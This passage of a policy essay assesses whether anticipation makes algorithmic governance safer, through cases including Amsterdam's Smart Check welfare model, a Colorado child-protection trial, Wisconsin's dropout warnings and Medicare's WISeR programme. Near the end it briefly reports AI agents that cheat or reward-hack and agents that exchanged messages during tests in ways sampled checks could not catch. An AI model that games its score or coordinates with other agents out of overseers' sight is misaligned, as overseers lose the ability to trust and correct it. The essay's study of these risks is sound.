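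Compliance appears to have been poor. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider can't tell whether one of these employers uses no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

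The city has struggled to tell them apart too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but candidates who don't know a tool was used have no reason to complain.

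## Judging whether anticipation has made algorithmic governance safer

Foresight makes a decision system safer if the system then harms fewer people, harms them less, or lets the agency discover and reverse its mistakes sooner. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. HMRC eventually repaid the families whose child benefit it had wrongly stopped, so the mistake was reversible, but it had already affected about 14,400 families.

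To show that foresight caused an improvement, a researcher would need many agencies that all wanted a model, and would randomly assign half of them to examine their targets, data and likely responses before building anything. The researcher would then compare harm in the two groups, using a measure that no agency was trying to improve. The comparison would have to include agencies that decided not to build, because a project abandoned in time leaves no failed system to count. It would also have to include mistakes made by the caseworkers whom a model would replace. The evidence from Amsterdam, Colorado and Wisconsin bears only on narrower questions.

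### Amsterdam: a careful project that failed

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's screening. It was supposed to send fewer people for investigation, find a higher proportion of real errors and avoid bias.

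Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes unusually thorough preparation. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte both approved the project. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

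The city tested the model on past applications, where a flag had no consequences for anyone. It defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group. The first version failed this test, so the developers reweighted the training cases until the difference by nationality had largely gone. They then used the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. The table combines Pulitzer Center's account with Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, for which the city ran tests the journalists had designed.

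| Who chose the cases | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Men and people without Dutch nationality |
| Reweighted model, on past applications | Little difference by nationality; the difference between men and women remained |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

In the pilot, the model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The two accounts differ on how the city made this comparison. Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced them, which would mean the city could compare its results only with caseworkers' results from earlier periods. The city stopped the project in November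 2023, after spending an estimated €535,000.

Part of this failure was predictable. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. In the training data, that score means the odds that a case deserves investigation are 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. If exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, but only 7% of real applicants do, the odds for a real applicant with that score fall to 1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93), or 0.096, which is a chance of about 9%. A threshold that looked like "more likely than not" would therefore have sent many people for investigation on weak grounds. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

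The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 108 of the men and 132 of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, though he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The official in charge thought continuing would be hard to justify.

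The preparation did not prevent the failure, and the model had even appeared ready in the test on past applications. But the city found the problem after 1,600 applications, whereas the Dutch national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. The comparison favours Amsterdam, because any pilot affects fewer people than a national scheme. Still, a pilot protects people only if someone acts on its results. Before its pilot, Amsterdam had promised in the Dutch government's algorithm register to determine afterwards whether the new way of working was better for the city's citizens, and it kept that promise. HMRC also ran a pilot, but expanded a different process from the one it had tested.

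### Colorado: a trial judged on injuries

The best evidence that a tool with a known gap can still do good comes from a randomised trial in one large Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. For randomly selected households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether each child would enter foster care within two years. Allegheny County's tool predicts much the same outcome, and that target has the same faults here.

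Grimon and Mills judged the tool by hospital records, which the developers had not used to build it. Their harm index averages six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. In the table, a lower number is better.

| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21%) | 0.068 |
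| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60%) | 0.004 |

The injury result was 34 fewer admissions per 1,000 children, with a 95% interval from 71 fewer to 3 more. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes was significant at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. The tool probably helped, but by how much is uncertain. The trial is also part of a research programme co-led by one of the tool's developers, though public registration of the design and the use of outside hospital data both make a biased result less likely.

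A study that measured success by the tool's own target would have missed the benefit. Grimon and Mills found no clear change in removals, but their trial was too small to detect even a fairly large one. Repeat reports did not clearly fall either.

The tool also worked differently from how a designer might expect. Teams did not investigate more children with high scores, and the total number of investigations stayed the same. Notes from their meetings suggest the score gave them a quick summary of the family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new or worrying in the latest call. They also seem to have considered which children an investigation would help, which the model couldn't predict. In simulations, following the score automatically did worse than leaving the decision to staff who had seen it.

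The evidence on inequality is weaker. The estimates suggest that the tool cut differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children by 50% to 80%, but chance could explain this. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which the researchers withdrew after finding an error in how their software calculated it. Teams with the tool did investigate fewer Black children with low scores, but only 170 children in the whole trial were Black.

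The county had taken several precautions against the gap between removal and harm. Staff knew what the score predicted and which records it used. Their training included cases in which the score should not decide the outcome, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. Investigators, who can recommend removing a child, did not have access to the tool. The trial compared using the tool under these precautions with having no tool, so it can't show how much the precautions contributed. A county that bought the same model and told staff to follow its scores might get a very different result.

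### Wisconsin: accurate warnings with little to show for them

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a risk score for every pupil in the middle grades. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and race, to predict whether the pupil would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk.

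The researchers tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils just either side of a cut-off. Pupils who narrowly get a "high risk" label are almost the same as those who narrowly avoid it, so a difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6), and the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, but both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The estimates apply only to pupils near a cut-off, and pupils at much greater risk may have gained more or less.

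The score indicated which pupils might drop out, and the department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Without that record, even a clear failure would be hard to explain, because schools may have ignored the warnings or offered help that didn't work.

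Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, and five of them account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Once the researchers knew about a pupil's school and district, adding personal details improved the predictions only slightly. They argue that directing help to pupils by school and district would raise graduation at least as much as using individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be much easier to act on, since a state can give money or training to a school. The researchers warn against assuming the same holds in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

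Individual scores also introduced an unfairness that school-level targeting might have avoided. A lower score meant higher predicted risk, and among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had a score of about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would therefore have helped the White pupils first. The developers could have found this by plotting scores against graduation for each group, the same chart that exposed the fault in the health-cost tool.

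### What early checks can save

Part of the argument for anticipation is that the same problems recur, so a designer who knows the earlier cases has a good idea of where to look. Amsterdam's training labels came from cases that staff had already chosen to investigate, as did the labels for child protection and tax audits. Wisconsin predicted risk without considering whom an intervention would help, and critics often raise this objection to predictive systems.

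The case for anticipation also rests on early corrections being easier than late ones. Changing only the health-cost tool's target cut its measured bias by 84%. Wang and colleagues describe a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was harder to correct because it was already in wide use. The American company Epic released it in 2017, claiming a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before a 2021 study measured its score at 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. A hospital could have discovered the weaker performance by first running the model on its own patients without using its predictions in their care.

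Hindsight makes such failures look easier to foresee than they were. People who study them already know what went wrong, and they rarely study the systems that worked. A long list of possible gaps will contain the right one for almost any failure, along with many that never appear. Testing an agency's foresight would require recording its forecasts before launch, with probabilities, and counting the false alarms as well as the hits. The reward-hacking forecasts of Deng and colleagues passed a test of this kind, but only for exploits the researchers already knew about.

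### Are the flaws built in?

Wang and colleagues doubt that better preparation can rescue most systems of this kind. Their seven objections are that:

- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision;
- the target mismeasures the goal;
- the training data differ from the cases the system will meet;
- individual futures are hard to predict;
- accuracy differs between groups;
- people can't effectively contest a decision;
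- people change their behaviour in response.

Wang and colleagues argue that a developer can't remove these flaws without giving up what made the system attractive. For example, a meaningful appeal requires an explanation, access to the data and a person with time to reconsider the case. An agency that provides all this loses much of the saving it expected from automation. To learn which interventions work, the agency would have to run experiments and perhaps wait years for the results. Civil society groups have usually had to prove that a system does harm. To shift the burden of proof to developers, Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for them to answer first.

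The Colorado trial is the strongest evidence against a blanket rejection. The tool had a poor target and selective labels, but children seem to have been safer with it. An objection can be true of a system without being serious enough to outweigh its benefits. Finding evidence for all seven objections in eight systems doesn't show how much harm any of those systems did. Wisconsin's results support the first objection more than the fourth. The scores ranked pupils well, but about 70% of those labelled high risk graduated, so the label was a poor guide to whether any one pupil would graduate.

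The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Wang and colleagues say their criticisms apply less strongly when a person treats the score as one factor among several, as the Colorado teams did. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative avoids its faults without causing other serious harm. But they reject putting a system into use before anyone has shown that no such alternative exists. A developer with a trial like Colorado's would have a good answer to that objection, but very few developers have such a trial.

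### Good statistics and real outcomes

Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on *Against Predictive Optimization*, has since made a broader criticism in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. For example, when Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges elsewhere, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been, and no test of the model would have revealed that difference between judges.

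Passing a test can also help a company defend a bad product. Companies that sell hiring software advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether its scores predict good work. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool got a much higher score when they added a bookshelf to the background of the same video. A tool like this could still pass the kind of audit New York City requires.

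This criticism also applies to many of the methods for finding gaps, because they measure statistical properties. A chart of illness against risk score can show that the wrong patients come first, but not whether the extra care helps them. Such tests are still useful for rejecting a bad design with little effort. An agency makes a mistake when it treats a pass as proof of safety, as Amsterdam nearly did. It could reduce that danger by writing down before a pilot what result would make it stop, which would make a bad result harder to explain away. Amsterdam, for example, might have set a maximum number of people to flag and a minimum proportion of investigations that had to find an error.

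Narayanan also questions whether officials can state their goals in advance. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by choosing between particular policies, rather than by ranking their values first and then finding a policy to match. An official may be unable to say how much speed to give up for accuracy, but can still prefer one plan for a benefits office to another.

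If Lindblom was right, an agency that fills in the "ideal target" column only at the start may write down something its officials don't really want. Giving officials concrete policies to compare, as the tax-audit simulation did, may help. Narayanan similarly suggests that agencies may have to settle their goals while they build and test a model. Officials should therefore treat the first version of the screening table as a draft and return to it once they have seen the results.

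### When the gap pays

An institution may also understand a gap and have a reason to keep it. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, has been testing a programme called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026) reports that the agency in charge, CMS, pays these companies a percentage of the savings from denied claims. The programme is meant to reduce wasteful care, but a company earns money from a denial whether or not the care was wasteful.

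The waste is real. The average cost of one group of products, skin substitutes, rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF reported in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. CMS also foresaw the danger in its payment scheme. It requires licensed clinicians to make any recommendation not to pay, and says it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates.

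The penalty needed to deter wrongful refusals depends on how many patients appeal. Suppose a company keeps 20% of what it saves, and wrongly refuses ten patients a $1,000 injection. If one patient appeals and wins, the company still earns $200 from each of the other nine, so it profits unless the penalty for the tenth exceeds $1,800. If only one patient in a hundred appeals, the penalty would have to exceed $19,800. A low appeal rate may mean that the decisions are good, or that patients in pain have given up or paid for the treatment themselves.

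HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that CMS's actuary warned that the companies, which could keep up to 25% of the savings, had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The newsletter campaigns against the programme, but it says the warning comes from CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. If the account is right, the actuary foresaw the gap and the programme went ahead with the incentive in place.

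Early results don't show whether the warning has come true. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* that compared the six states with others. Use of the targeted services fell by about 20%, while services that needed no approval showed no significant change. The programme therefore probably caused the fall, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the lost care was wasteful. CMS could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals. It could then pay companies for correct decisions, including approvals, so that they would have no financial reason to prefer one answer.

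### Legal duties to look ahead

Some governments now require agencies to assess a system before using it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The answers determine an impact level from I to IV, and higher levels have stricter requirements for review and human involvement. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess the effects of many "high-risk" systems on fundamental rights before using them, and provides for a public register of such systems.

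These duties can make an agency ask who might be harmed and how it would respond, but not necessarily whether the algorithm's target matches the intended goal. A department could accurately describe a health-cost model, list the groups it affects and name the person responsible for oversight without noticing that cost is a poor measure of illness. A short extra requirement to include a completed screening table in the assessment would help.

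Narayanan calls the EU's approach comprehensive but wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether it would work or lead to "compliance theater". Experience with similar duties gives reason for caution. The IRS used two AI systems without a written impact assessment, and HMRC played down the burden of its child benefit checks in its equality assessment. In Australia, the ombudsman found that an agency had not carried out transparency recommendations made after Robodebt. An assessment also helps only if someone has the power to act on it. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reports that the GAO ruled in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before launching it, but the programme continued.

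To judge whether such a law helps agencies anticipate problems, researchers could measure how often an assessment leads an agency to change a target, delay a launch or abandon a project. The number of completed forms can't show this. Researchers could also compare the risks named in published assessments with the complaints, appeals and court cases that followed. If the assessments rarely mention the problems that later occur, agencies are completing the paperwork without anticipating those problems. In Amsterdam's project, the pilot and the decision to stop did more to protect applicants than the assessments did, which suggests that a stronger law might also require a pilot and a decision on whether to continue.

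### From known domains to general-purpose agents

All this evidence comes from systems with one task and one recorded target. A general-purpose agent, which can read documents, write messages and use software, may do hundreds of tasks for the same office, so there is no single label to compare with the goal. There may also be no past failures for a task that nobody has automated.

The questions apply to new settings better than the numbers do. An office can still ask what counts as success, who records it, and how the agent could raise the score without doing the work. It can also check a random sample of finished cases. If staff examine 300 and find no serious error, the true rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of cases. But this estimate holds only for the same model, instructions and mix of tasks. Phan and colleagues found that changing a single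 sentence could greatly alter how often an agent cheated, so an office that changes its instructions or upgrades its model has to check a new sample.

Sampling also works badly for rare failures that affect many people at once. Checking cases one at a time would not have revealed the agents that exchanged messages during OpenAI's tests, because the problem lay in what they did together. Restricting what an agent can access gives more protection against such failures.

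An agency can sometimes bring an unfamiliar system back into a known domain by giving it a narrower job. If an agent only tells benefit claimants which documents are missing, staff can check its results and easily correct its mistakes. If the same agent also decides who is lying, the agency faces all the old problems with fraud labels and has little experience in predicting how the agent will behave. However well the agent has done the first job, the agency should test it separately before giving it the second.

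### When not to build

Sometimes an agency should decide not to build the system. It has good reason to stop if it has no independent measure of the goal, or if staff couldn't do anything useful with a high score. The case is stronger when the system penalises people than when it helps them, and when people can't go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues draw similar distinctions, and note that a holiday advertisement needs much less justification than a decision to jail someone.

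Money spent on a model could instead pay for more of the service. Suppose a school district has $1 million for tutoring, which costs $1,000 a pupil, and 30% of its pupils need it. If the district picks 1,000 pupils at random, it will reach about 300 who need help. If it spends $200,000 on a model, it can tutor only 800 pupils, and more than 37.5% of them must need tutoring for the model to do better than random selection. Many models would easily do so, but the fair comparison is often with teachers' recommendations or a simple rule, which cost little and are much better than chance.

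Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives. An agency can use published categories, such as income and family size, which people can understand and challenge. When nobody can reliably predict who will benefit most, it can hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It can also try to remove the shortage that made ranking necessary. One Amsterdam councillor thought the city could have spent the money on staff to talk to people in person. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who had advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. That algorithm would also need checking, but anyone it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

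Refusing to build a tool can also harm people, though the harm is harder to see. If the Colorado estimate is right, a county that rejected the tool because of its poor target would have had about 34 more injury admissions per 1,000 children. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. A data scientist who had worked on Smart Check called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
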